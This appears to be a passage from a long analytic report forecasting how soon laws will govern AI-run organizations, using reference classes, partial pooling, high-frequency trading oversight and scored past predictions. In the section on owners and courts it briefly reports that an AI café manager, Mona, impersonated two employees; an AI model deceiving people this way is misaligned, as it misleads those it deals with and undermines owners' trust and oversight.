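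Franklin would start by finding which features are relevant, and would ideally use the class of cases that share all of them. If that class is too small, the forecaster has to combine wider classes that may conflict. Franklin calls this problem "unsolved" and illustrates it with an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher. In the example, 99 percent of Texans are millionaires but only 1 percent of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers, so it is unclear how likely Jones is to be a millionaire.

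### Partial pooling

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between trusting a group completely and ignoring it. Partial pooling moves the group's average toward the average of all the cases, and moves it further when the group is small. The calculation uses logarithms, for the same reasons as the lognormal curve. Let *B* be the variance between the true averages of the groups, *W* the variance of the cases within a group and *n* the number of cases in the group. The weight on the group's own average is then

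*B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*),

and the rest of the weight goes to the average of all twelve.

Suppose *B* is 0.3 and *W* is 0.6. For the two cases in which industry sought the law, *W*/*n* is 0.3, so the weight is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or one half. The logarithms of 7 and 12 average 2.215, and the logarithms of all twelve lags average 2.738. The pooled estimate for this group is halfway between these averages, at 2.477. This corresponds to about 12 years, compared with 9 years without pooling.

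| What prompted the law | Cases | Group average (years) | Weight on group | Pooled estimate (years) | 80% interval for the next case (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry demand | 2 | 9 | 0.50 | 12 | 4 to 36 |
| Financial collapse | 3 | 17 | 0.60 | 17 | 6 to 49 |
| Long public grievance | 4 | 29 | 0.67 | 23 | 8 to 68 |

The intervals combine the variation within a group with the remaining uncertainty about its average. They are slightly too narrow because they treat *B*, *W* and the average of all the cases as known.

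The two variances sum to 0.9, close to the total variance of 0.86 in the logarithms of the twelve lags, but dividing that sum into 0.3 and 0.6 is a judgment. The nine grouped cases suggest about 0.13 between groups and 0.52 within them. With those figures, the weight on the industry-sought pair falls to about a third and the estimate rises to 13 years. Whatever the variances, the estimate stays between 9 years, the pair's own average, and 15.5 years, the average of all twelve. This range is narrow compared with the interval of 4 to 36 years for the next case, so disagreement about how much to pool matters less than the variation among individual lags.

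### Which group AI-run organizations resemble

The owners of AI-run organizations may come to want a law. A bank might hesitate to lend to a company whose manager can't legally sign for the loan, and insurers would find it easier to set a price if a statute specified who is responsible for the manager's decisions. Companies developing driverless cars wanted Nevada's law for a similar reason. But radio stations needed a law because they couldn't stop the interference by themselves, whereas Andon Labs avoids most legal difficulties by holding the lease and employing the staff. As long as this arrangement works, owners have little reason to ask Congress for a law.

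A financial collapse is also possible. Many AI-run firms might depend on the same few models and make the same mistake at once, for example by borrowing too much on the same demand forecast. Existing AI-run firms are far too small to cause a crisis, and nobody can say when larger ones might, so the collapse group is more useful for a conditional forecast. If AI-run firms did cause a crash, the American cases suggest that Congress would act within about two to four years.

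The argument for putting AI-run organizations in the grievance group is that harm from AI managers may be spread thinly over workers, suppliers and customers, as harm from railroad rates was over farmers. People who each lose a little are slow to organize against owners who gain a lot. On the other hand, the farmers' movement won its state laws about forty years after the first railroad opened. State legislators are already writing bills about "robot CEOs", although only a handful of tiny businesses come close to having one.

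Based on the evidence available in late 2026, the grievance group is the closest match for the United States, because owners don't need a law and no collapse has happened. The early bills are a good reason to hold this view tentatively. Giving the grievance group half the weight and the other two groups a quarter each produces an average of 18 years, again calculated in logarithms. This is only a little longer than the 15.5 years from weighting all twelve cases equally. Both figures measure the wait for a first statute from either Congress or the EU.

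### When each side picks its own class

Advocates can pick the class of cases that suits their argument, just as they can pick the dates. A company that wants to delay regulation could cite radio and airlines as proof that Congress acts promptly once a law is needed, and a campaigner could cite railroads and cars as proof that waiting is dangerous.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued for years about whether cases that differ in kind can be combined. In a mailing list exchange, Yudkowsky argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that no past events were similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require nearly identical cases. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that somebody had called unprecedented, seeing how often and how soon they came true, and using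 multiple regression to allow for their other characteristics. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N, and objected that a person who invents a class after asking the question already has an idea of what it will show.

Hanson applied the approach in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he inferred that another jump was perhaps overdue and that the economy might then double every week to month. He also warned that people would find excuses to treat the next case as an exception.

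One writer compared belief in a coming AI transformation with past beliefs in the arrival of a new world, and said those had never come true. Yudkowsky instead compared the transformation with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he said the argument had become "reference class tennis" and pointed out that, whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled their class all along.

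Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for simpler tasks. Japanese students who expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline finished 1 day before, which was when they said they usually finished. He argued that forecasting from past cases works here because the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to one another.

The twelve lags may meet this condition better than one might expect. Railroads, swaps and telephone hacking differ so much that an AI-run organization could differ from them no more than they differ from one another, unless its speed sets it apart. But cases this varied can't support a confident forecast of when oversight will begin.

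Part of the dispute is over the term "outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that people now use it for many different methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. By his rough guess, only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class, but the rest benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method. A critical reviewer replies on the same page that the distinction is still useful and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo stood by his stronger advice, though he called the reviewer's version sensible.

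He distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which by his definition can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, a forecast from radio and airlines alone is an analogy, even if it comes with an average and an interval, and the full table is only a weak reference class.

Forecasters can limit their freedom to choose reference classes in several ways. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser recommends using several classes, weighting them by relevance, and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". A commenter asked whether combining classes this way turns the exercise back into an inside view. Another replied that it does, but so does picking a single favourite class because it gives the right answer. A third suggested fixing the set of views before formulating the problem, which would remove much of the arbitrariness.

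For regulatory lags, fixing the classes in advance would mean publishing each group's rule, cases and weight before calculating any average. It is too late to do this for the twelve cases here because their lags are already known. A researcher could still write the rules now and give them, with a new list of capabilities, to coders who have not seen the table. The coders would use only features observable in each capability's early years, such as whether companies were asking for a law. That would rule out "long public grievance" as a label and show whether the industry-sought cases still have shorter lags. Until then, a report should give the 12, 17 and 23 years from the three groups alongside the 15.5 years from all the cases together.

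## Whether machine speed puts AI-run organizations outside the record

Speed is the most likely difference between AI-run organizations and all twelve earlier cases, if anything separates them. A board that decides once a week makes 780 decisions in 15 years, the median lag in the twelve-case table. A system that decides every minute makes that many in 13 hours, and nearly eight million in 15 years. If this difference gives a forecaster reason to expect a longer or shorter lag, AI-run organizations are not exchangeable with the earlier cases, and the twelve lags are a poor guide to the next lag.

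The argument from speed usually combines four claims: AI-run organizations act faster than human ones, their abilities change faster, they can do harm before anyone notices, and oversight may itself speed up. Each could affect the length of the regulatory lag, or only the amount of damage done during it. Only the length matters for forecasting when oversight will begin.

### The length of a lag and its cost

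Acting faster mainly increases the harm. In the formula *cL* for total harm, speed raises the yearly harm *c* but doesn't change the lag *L*, because Congress doesn't meet more often when companies make more decisions.

Comparing 780 decisions with eight million is misleading even as a measure of cost, because a board is the slowest part of a human company, and the buyers and store managers below it also make decisions every minute. Many of Luna's decisions at Andon Market concern things like greeting cards, which the supplier delivers no faster to an AI manager than to a human one. More importantly, one change to an AI manager's model or instructions can alter all its decisions at once. A bad policy that would take months to spread through the branches of a human company could reach every branch of an AI-run company overnight.

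Speed could shorten the lag if it brought on the first disaster sooner. Three of the twelve lags include a market crash, so each of these can be split into the wait for the crash and the time taken to respond. The last column shows what the lag would have been if the crash had come in a tenth of the time and the response had taken as long as it did.

| Capability | Wait for the crash (years) | Response (years) | Actual lag (years) | Lag with an earlier crash (years) |
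|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-sold securities | 10, to 1929 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| High-frequency trading | 12, to 2010 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Swaps | 27, to 2008 | 2 | 29 | 5 |

How long a practice takes to alarm regulators seems to depend more on how quickly it spreads than on how quickly each participant acts. High-frequency traders already acted in thousandths of a second, but their markets didn't have a crash that alarmed regulators for 12 years, because the practice first had to become common. Machine speed alone may therefore not make a forecast from the record far too long.

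Rapid changes in AI's abilities could lengthen or shorten the lag. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 statement on AI policy, observes that regulators built for slower change struggle to keep up, and that governments are tempted to wait because experts disagree about what form advanced AI will take and which rules would suit it. But a sudden advance can also prompt legislators to act, as ChatGPT did when the EU was finishing its AI Act. Rapid change has a clearer effect on working oversight than on a first statute, because an approval goes out of date whenever the owner changes the model.

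Regulatory lags grow longer when nobody notices the harm, because nobody asks for a law against it. This happened for decades with asbestos, but AI-run organizations differ in how much can happen before anyone detects the harm. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limits and that some incidents could go unreported. It illustrates the risk with a May 2026 case at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. AI managers' messages and transactions usually leave a written record that can help investigators, but officials can use it only if they have a right to see it and know that they should look.

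Faster oversight could mean faster lawmaking, which would shorten the lag, or faster supervision once a law exists, which would reduce the harm afterwards. An AI system can draft a bill in minutes, but the bill still needs hearings and a majority vote. High-frequency trading provides some evidence on both kinds of speed.

### High-frequency trading as a test

High-frequency trading grew from almost nothing in 1998 to roughly 55 percent of trading in American shares and 40 percent in European ones by the mid-2010s. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average had one of its largest falls within a day, losing nearly 1,000 points in several minutes before rebounding, according to a summary in beSpacific's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). American markets already had circuit breakers, which automatically halt all trading after a large fall. None triggered, because the lowest threshold was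 a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and it was down a little over 9 percent at its worst.

Five weeks later, on June 10, the SEC approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a share for five minutes across all American exchanges whenever its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes (SEC 2010). The rules covered only companies in the S&P 500 index and ran as a trial until December. In September the SEC extended them to companies in the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds, and announced clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades (SEC 2010).

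ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reports that the SEC approved a system to replace the pauses on May 31, 2012. The new system prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent price. For the more heavily traded shares, the band was 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*. This system too began as a one-year trial, and the SEC made it permanent only in 2019.

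Rules for the trading firms themselves took much longer. In June 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, announced proposals that included making unregistered high-frequency firms register with the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The SEC adopted a rule of this kind in February 2024, and a federal court in Texas struck it down that November. Congress did even less. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) found no bill in that session of Congress that dealt directly with the practice, although several would have taxed financial transactions generally.

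The EU did pass a general law, MiFID II, in 2014. The European Commission had proposed it in 2011, and an "intense political debate" followed, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II / MiFIR series* (2014). The law's text, in the EU's *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep records good enough for the authorities to check their compliance. The rules were to apply from January 2017, but the Commission postponed them to January 3, 2018 because, IPE reports, national authorities and trading venues could not finish the necessary data systems in time.

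The SEC's narrow fix, circuit breakers, took five weeks from the crash, while the EU's general law took four years to pass and more than seven and a half to start applying. The SEC could move quickly because it already had the power to approve exchange rules, the exchanges wrote the proposals themselves, and circuit breakers were a familiar tool. The EU had to decide who counted as a high-frequency trader and what duties such firms had to others, and governments and members of parliament disagreed about both. Exchanges and the public affairs firms they hired held at least 49 meetings about the law with British members of the European Parliament alone.

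The EU's lag, counted from 1998, was 16 years to the statute and 20 years to its application. The statute for the fastest actors in the table therefore took about as long as the median case. This is modest evidence that machine speed does not by itself change the length of a lag. Counting from the rapid growth of 2005 would shorten the lag to the statute to 9 years and weaken this evidence.

The circuit breakers also show that supervision can run at machine speed once people have written the rule. A computer pauses trading in the share without waiting for an official to notice a problem. But an automatic check catches only what its designers thought to measure. The older breakers measured the whole market, which stayed just above the threshold on May 6, so they did not trigger even though some individual shares traded at absurd prices.

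### One supervised industry and whole organizations

High-frequency trading is only one case, and conditions were unusually favourable for quick oversight. The SEC was already supervising the stock exchanges. Most trades passed through venues that recorded them and could stop them. The harm was visible in prices within minutes, and the exchanges could cancel some of the bad trades afterwards.

An AI-run organization would have few of these features. It would hire people, sign leases, borrow money and write to city officials, and no single venue would record all of that. Nobody has a measure of its conduct that could trigger a circuit breaker after a 10 percent change. A regulator could perhaps freeze the organization's bank account when spending passed some limit, but couldn't cancel a wrongful dismissal as easily as a trade, and might never hear of the dismissal. A five-week response is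 therefore plausible only for a narrow problem that an agency already has the power and data to handle.

The same conditions may have lengthened the wait for a general law, since the SEC could act without Congress. If no agency felt responsible for AI-run organizations, a crisis would put more pressure on legislators than the flash crash did. The trading programs were also narrow tools that determined when to buy and sell, while people ran the firms and decided whether to open an office or hire a lobbyist.

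### Whether lawmaking has sped up

Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, compared the EU's progress on AI with its earlier progress on data protection. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The OECD issued AI principles in 2019, and the EU proposed its AI law in April 2021. Percy and colleagues concluded that AI had moved from widely discussed principles to proposed regulation about twice as fast as data protection had.

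The raw dates give a much larger difference, 15 years compared with 2. The researchers chose the more cautious figure because the OECD may have been late to discuss data protection and early to discuss AI. They had reason to be cautious about AI, since an earlier review counted 84 sets of AI principles, the first of which dated from 2011, ten years before the EU's proposal.

There is another problem with the comparison, which is that it ends with an adopted law for data protection and with a mere proposal for AI. The two can now be compared on equal terms:

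| Stage | Data protection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles to EU proposal | 10 years, 1980 to 1990 | 2 years, 2019 to 2021 |
| EU proposal to adopted law | 5 years, 1990 to 1995 | 3 years, 2021 to 2024 |
| Total | 15 years | 5 years |

By these dates, AI law went from OECD principles to adoption three times as fast. Most of the time saved came before the proposal, when officials were deciding whether to legislate. Bargaining over the text between governments and parliament shortened only from 5 years to 3. This suggests that public attention can make a legislature start sooner but does less to shorten the bargaining.

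One comparison can't establish a trend, and this one measures only the last part of a regulatory lag, since companies were storing personal data on computers well before 1980 and using machine learning well before 2019. Percy and colleagues regarded the speed as a mixed blessing, because a hurried law may be ineffective and a weak early one can give the public a false sense of security. Because the comparison concerns the EU, it is a reason for forecasters to allow for a shorter wait in Europe, but it is little evidence about Congress, which had passed neither a general data protection law nor a general AI law by late 2026.

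### The case for leaving the record behind

Some people think AI-run organizations will differ from every earlier case in ways that matter more than the speed of their decisions. No railroad or trading firm could redesign or copy the minds that ran it, or have them do most of its lobbying and legal work at almost no cost.

Redesign is the most radical of these. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, starting a cycle of self-improvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the technology well but also has a stake in its importance. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that such a cycle will begin within 2 to 10 years. Only three of the twelve lags were shorter than ten years. If the forecast is right, AI managers may well be designing better AI managers before any statute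 covers them, and a legislature would be responding to organizations very different from those that first drew its attention.

In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that AI workers would expand each leading AI company's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who doubt forecasts like the Foundation's, objected that the supposed single prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment among the mounting evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

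Copying AI managers could shorten the time between their first use and widespread use. A retailer opening a hundred shops has to find and train a hundred human managers, while an owner whose AI manager works well can start a hundred copies at once. Each shop would still need premises, stock and staff, but online businesses have fewer such limits. Copies also make enforcement harder, since closing one badly behaved organization leaves the others running.

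Cheap lobbying and legal work are the features most likely to lengthen a lag. Industries have always lobbied, so the twelve lags already reflect ordinary lobbying, but those 49 meetings took up the time of highly paid people. An AI-run organization could write a tailored submission to every legislator and file thousands of detailed comments on a proposed rule, and American agencies must answer the significant ones. It could also sue, and AI has already made lawsuits much easier to file, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in a 2026 lecture. Courts struck down both OSHA's 1989 exposure limits and the SEC's registration rule for trading firms, so more litigation could delay working oversight by years even after Congress had acted.

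Regulators and campaigners can use the same tools, so part of this advantage may cancel out. The companies will probably still be ahead at first, because they can adopt new software faster than a government agency can buy it. None of this had been tested on a large scale by late 2026. Andon Labs, for instance, decided when to replace the model that ran its Stockholm café, and Mona had no part in designing the new one.

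### The case for keeping the record

The best-known argument for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, first adopting those products, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a breakthrough in the first does not remove the limits in the others. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to reorganize their buildings, work and hiring around it.

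The essay also questions whether speed matters in most work. Fast calculation is decisive in chess, but few real tasks reward it. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. The essay cites the flash crash as an example of successful regulation, because the authorities responded to a new danger with circuit breakers.

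If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, AI-run organizations will spread over decades, as railroads and cars did. Legislatures would then have more time to respond before such organizations became common, though they might not use it. The essay lists several industries in which regulation ended a race to cut corners on safety, including steamboats, meatpacking and mining. But steamboats carried passengers for 31 years before the first federal safety law, and Congress had to pass a stronger one in 1852. These examples support the view that law eventually catches up, but cases like these also produce the long lags in the twelve-case table.

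*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, disputes drawing conclusions about AI from past technologies and suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The journalist Derek Thompson took a middle position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he accepted their account of slow effects on jobs but thought AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary government action.

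### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

In their 2025 guide to the essay, on the website AI as Normal Technology, the authors explained why they had said so little about self-improving AI. They argued that many limits on an AI system's power, such as regulation and customers' habits, lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also wrote that if they turned out to be wrong, they would probably be completely wrong. For a forecaster, this suggests two distinct possibilities, one in which the record applies and one in which it fails badly, with little in between.

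*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 reply to Thompson, concedes that an attacker can do harm without waiting for the slow process of adoption. It also concedes that the American government is bad at ordinary policymaking, after decades of accumulating procedures and points at which somebody can block a decision. It reports no concrete federal action so far, even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and transparency. It recommends improving society's ability to withstand harm, but its account of policymaking matters more here because it implies that Congress may now be slower than it was in most of the table's cases.

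In a July lecture, transcribed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He doubted that even self-improvement would transform the economy quickly, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Testing a new medicine on patients, for instance, often takes 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer is.

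He also gave a reason to expect large AI-run organizations later. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same result each time and recognizing a failed attempt. He argued that, for the time being, an agent could have any two of these properties but not all three: being general-purpose, working without people, and handling high-stakes tasks. An agent managing a large company would need all three.

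Later in the lecture, Narayanan called AI that owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI shares human values. He wants policy to prevent it. This matters for anyone who cites his work as evidence that AI-run organizations will follow the usual pattern, because his framework describes AI as a tool that people control. An organization in which AI makes most of the strategic decisions is close to what he wants to prevent.

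The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* makes a related argument that AI is a new kind of institution. It compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, and calls it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. Governments have long experience of restraining bureaucracies that nobody fully understands. The comparison fits a model that answers questions better than it fits Luna, which received a goal, a budget and a corporate card.

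### Owners, courts and automated supervision

Existing law is another reason to keep using the historical record, because it binds the owner whether the manager is a person or an AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general rules judges have developed over centuries are already equipped for new technology, and that legislators should not try to keep up with it by writing new statutes. On this view, early statutes rely on bad forecasts and invite capture by the companies they regulate. LawAI similarly notes that product liability, data protection and industry-specific rules applied to AI incidentally before the EU wrote a law specifically for it. If Mona served spoiled food, Andon Labs would be responsible like any other café owner.

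This argument gives better grounds for expecting less harm during the lag than for expecting a shorter lag. Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm in the meantime, but it also lets legislators postpone a statute. Courts usually act after somebody has suffered a loss, and a case can take years. Some general rules also assume a human mind. Fraud, for example, normally requires proof that somebody meant to deceive, and it is unclear who had that intent when Mona impersonated two employees.

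Automated supervision could make the years after a law passes much safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay recommends audits before and during use, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and automatic stops when it crosses a set limit. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every decision, because either the person would approve decisions without properly reviewing them or the organization would lose business to a less careful competitor. Automated tools reduce much of the concern about speed, because a program can check decisions every minute as easily as every week.

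Automated supervision systems can't start until somebody has the authority to install them and a connection to the organization's data. The EU delayed MiFID II by a year because computer systems weren't finished, even though the industry had kept electronic records for decades. Automated supervision is therefore a reason to expect less harm once oversight begins, but only a weak reason to expect oversight to begin sooner.

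### Projects whose managers thought them unique

People have often believed that the past had nothing to teach them about their own case. In their study of 219 information technology projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues linked this belief to higher cost overruns, and the pattern was even clearer for extreme overruns. Projects that their managers rated ten out of ten for uniqueness had a 37 percent risk of costing at least 76 percent more than estimated, compared with 1 percent for projects rated one.

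The study found no clear link between uniqueness and schedule overruns, the outcome closest to a regulatory lag, but that result rests on only 108 projects. The rank correlation between uniqueness and delay was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about half the time. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.2, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one. The study can't show that a forecaster who calls AI-run organizations unique will get the date wrong.

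The researchers also checked whether the managers were right. For all 59 projects rated seven or higher, they found an earlier or parallel project of a similar kind. Five of the 59 were compliance projects at banks that had each done such work before. This is a reason not to take claims of uniqueness at face value, but the test is easy to pass, because anyone who describes a project loosely enough can find a precedent for it. By that standard, AI-run organizations have precedents in the trusts, which changed who controlled companies, and in high-frequency trading, which handed decisions to machines. A forecaster can't tell from either precedent whether the timing will carry over.

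The same paper describes a better way to use a record that fits badly. A Swedish official needed to know how much the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations might exceed the estimate. Almost nobody had done such work in a planned way, and Flyvbjerg at first said he could not help. But the official had noticed that consultants estimated a lower risk than Flyvbjerg had measured for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense for a longer and less familiar task. The official proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and correcting them as experience accumulated, and this became Swedish policy.

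A year without oversight of a large AI-run company would probably allow at least as much harm as a year without oversight of a human-run company of the same size and kind, so past harm is a reasonable minimum. Past lags are a less reliable minimum for the length of the wait, because nobody knows whether the new lag will be shorter or longer than they were. An early disaster or quicker lawmaking would shorten it, while cheap litigation and a gridlocked Congress would lengthen it. A forecaster can still start from the twelve lags but should widen the range in both directions.

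## How accurate forecasts of this kind have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI-run organizations, because no legislature has passed the law in question. The closest substitute is to test the same method on cases with known answers, beginning with the twelve in the table.

### Predicting each case from the other eleven

The test removes one case, fits the lognormal curve to the other eleven lags, and compares the resulting 80 percent interval with the removed case's actual lag. Repeating this for every case gives twelve forecasts.

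| Capability | Central forecast (years) | 80% interval (years) | Actual lag (years) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 14 | 4 to 48 | 57 | No |
| Trusts | 16 | 4 to 64 | 8 | Yes |
| Mass-sold securities | 16 | 4 to 63 | 14 | Yes |
| Radio broadcasting | 17 | 4 to 64 | 7 | Yes |
| Airlines | 16 | 4 to 64 | 12 | Yes |
| Cars | 14 | 4 to 48 | 58 | No |
| Swaps | 15 | 4 to 57 | 29 | Yes |
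| Computer intrusion | 15 | 4 to 61 | 19 | Yes |
| High-frequency trading | 15 | 4 to 62 | 16 | Yes |
| Internet platforms | 15 | 4 to 58 | 26 | Yes |
| Crypto exchanges | 16 | 4 to 63 | 13 | Yes |
| Generative AI | 19 | 7 to 51 | 2 | No |

Nine of the twelve lags fall inside their 80 percent intervals, close to the 9.6 expected. The count is still nine, with the same three misses, if each lag ends when a regulator had working powers instead of at the first statute, though the lag for cars then falls only a few months outside its interval.

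Nine hits in twelve are weak evidence that regulatory lags vary about as much as the intervals imply, because that result is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 43 to 95 percent. The hits also show little skill, since someone who guessed "5 to 50 years" every time without seeing the table would also have scored nine. The central forecasts are a better measure of the method's precision, and half of them were wrong by a factor of about two or more.

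Generative AI is the most worrying miss, because it is the only AI case and a European law came five years before the forecast interval began. Congress, however, had gone four years without passing one by late 2026, so the same interval could still prove right for the United States.

The test uses later cases to predict earlier ones, which a real forecaster could not do. A stricter version uses only the laws that legislatures had already passed when each capability began. Someone forecasting the lag for cars in 1908 would have had only two earlier lags, for railroads and trusts, and the formula would have given a range from six weeks to 4,000 years. From 1965 on, the method makes six forecasts, each based on between five and ten earlier lags. Five succeed, and the one for generative AI fails, as it did in the first test.

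Neither version can detect survivorship bias, because all twelve cases ended in a law, or show whether AI-run organizations are similar enough to those cases to be forecast from them.

### Predictions about regulation that have come due

In notes from June 2013, Gwern Branwen predicted that there would be no significant regulation of high-frequency trading for years, because lobbyists in New York and London would resist it and the SEC moved slowly. The prediction was right about Congress, which had still passed no statute aimed at the practice thirteen years later, but wrong about European legislators, who passed MiFID II within a year. Since those rules did not apply until January 2018, one could argue that Branwen was right about rules in force. Branwen gave no date and did not define "significant", so the prediction cannot be scored properly.

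Branwen gave no date for driverless cars either, but described the first state laws as preliminary and collected other people's predictions. Sergey Brin of Google expected the public to have access to self-driving cars by 2017. Steven Shladover, who managed research on automated vehicles in California, did not expect anyone in the room to live to see a fully automated one on the road. Most experts reportedly thought the law would always require a person in the car. In 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, so Brin was about three years too early and the experts were too pessimistic about the law. The House passed a federal bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

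The notes also concluded that AI could advance rapidly for half a decade or more without meaningful political control. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the forecast was wrong for the EU, which passed an AI law in 2024. In the United States, about a year of the half-decade remained at the end of 2026.

Forecasting websites provide sharper tests because their questions have deadlines and written criteria. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, participants estimated the chance that a federal law setting binding requirements for AI systems or their development would pass before January 2026. The question excluded executive orders, research funding and general technology laws. It also excluded the Take It Down Act as too narrow, because that act regulates the publication of images. The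 crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* implies that the crowd's forecast was about 4 percent in May 2025. In January 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed the Take It Down Act as the only enacted law.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, did much worse. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* would resolve to yes if a law or executive order made it illegal for leading companies to publish dangerous models. Users put the chance at 43 percent in November 2024, according to a list of related questions in Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*. The figure had fallen to 15 percent by October 2025, and no such law or order followed.

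Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a market with only four participants, covered safety requirements strict enough to block a model. In April 2025, it put the chance of such a law at 34 percent before 2026 and 49 percent before 2027. None was in force by early December 2026. It also put the chance at 69 percent before 2029 and 66 percent before 2030, which is inconsistent because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030.

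A forecast based on the historical record would have been more accurate than the Manifold users' 43 percent. In the twelve-case table, Congress regulated capabilities less than ten years old at a rate of 1.8 percent a year, which gives about 2 percent for the 14 months from November 2024. The usual penalty for a forecast is the square of its error. Because the event didn't happen, the penalty is 0.18 for the 43 percent forecast and 0.0004 for the 2 percent forecast. The comparison somewhat favors the table, because the market also counted executive orders and because any low forecast scores well when the event doesn't happen.

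Past regulatory lags would have been a poor guide to when the EU would pass its AI Act. When ChatGPT appeared, the ten lags completed by then implied less than a 1 percent chance of a law within two years. But the European Commission had proposed the Act 19 months earlier, and anyone following the bill would have given a much higher figure. PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* Their last forecast was that it would pass on May 30, 2024, nine days after it did. By that spring only a formal vote by national governments remained, so the small error is less impressive than it looks.

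Other questions about the act had similarly late forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened less than two weeks before its deadline, and its 33 forecasters gave the endorsement, which did happen, a 62 percent chance. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, referring to the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The final forecast was 99 percent, and the answer was yes. These results show that people can follow a bill through its last stages, but they are no evidence that anyone can predict the date of a law years ahead, which a forecast about AI-run organizations requires.

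Some predictions turn out half true. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Within two months, in December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Supreme Court had not ruled when the review appeared. Similarly, a forecast of effective oversight would be half true if the first statute were weak.

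### A historical base rate applied to AI

Davidson's 2021 estimate of about 8 percent for AGI by the end of 2036 is the best-known attempt to forecast AI from historical base rates. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent. The deadline is ten years away, so the estimate cannot be checked yet. Events with an 8 percent chance do sometimes happen, so AGI arriving by then would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong.

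Even so, the earlier forecast looks too low. By late 2026 AI agents were proving famous conjectures and completing software jobs that take skilled people a day or longer, though they still fell short of doing nearly every cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. A later forecast, which combined the answers of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, was higher. It gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

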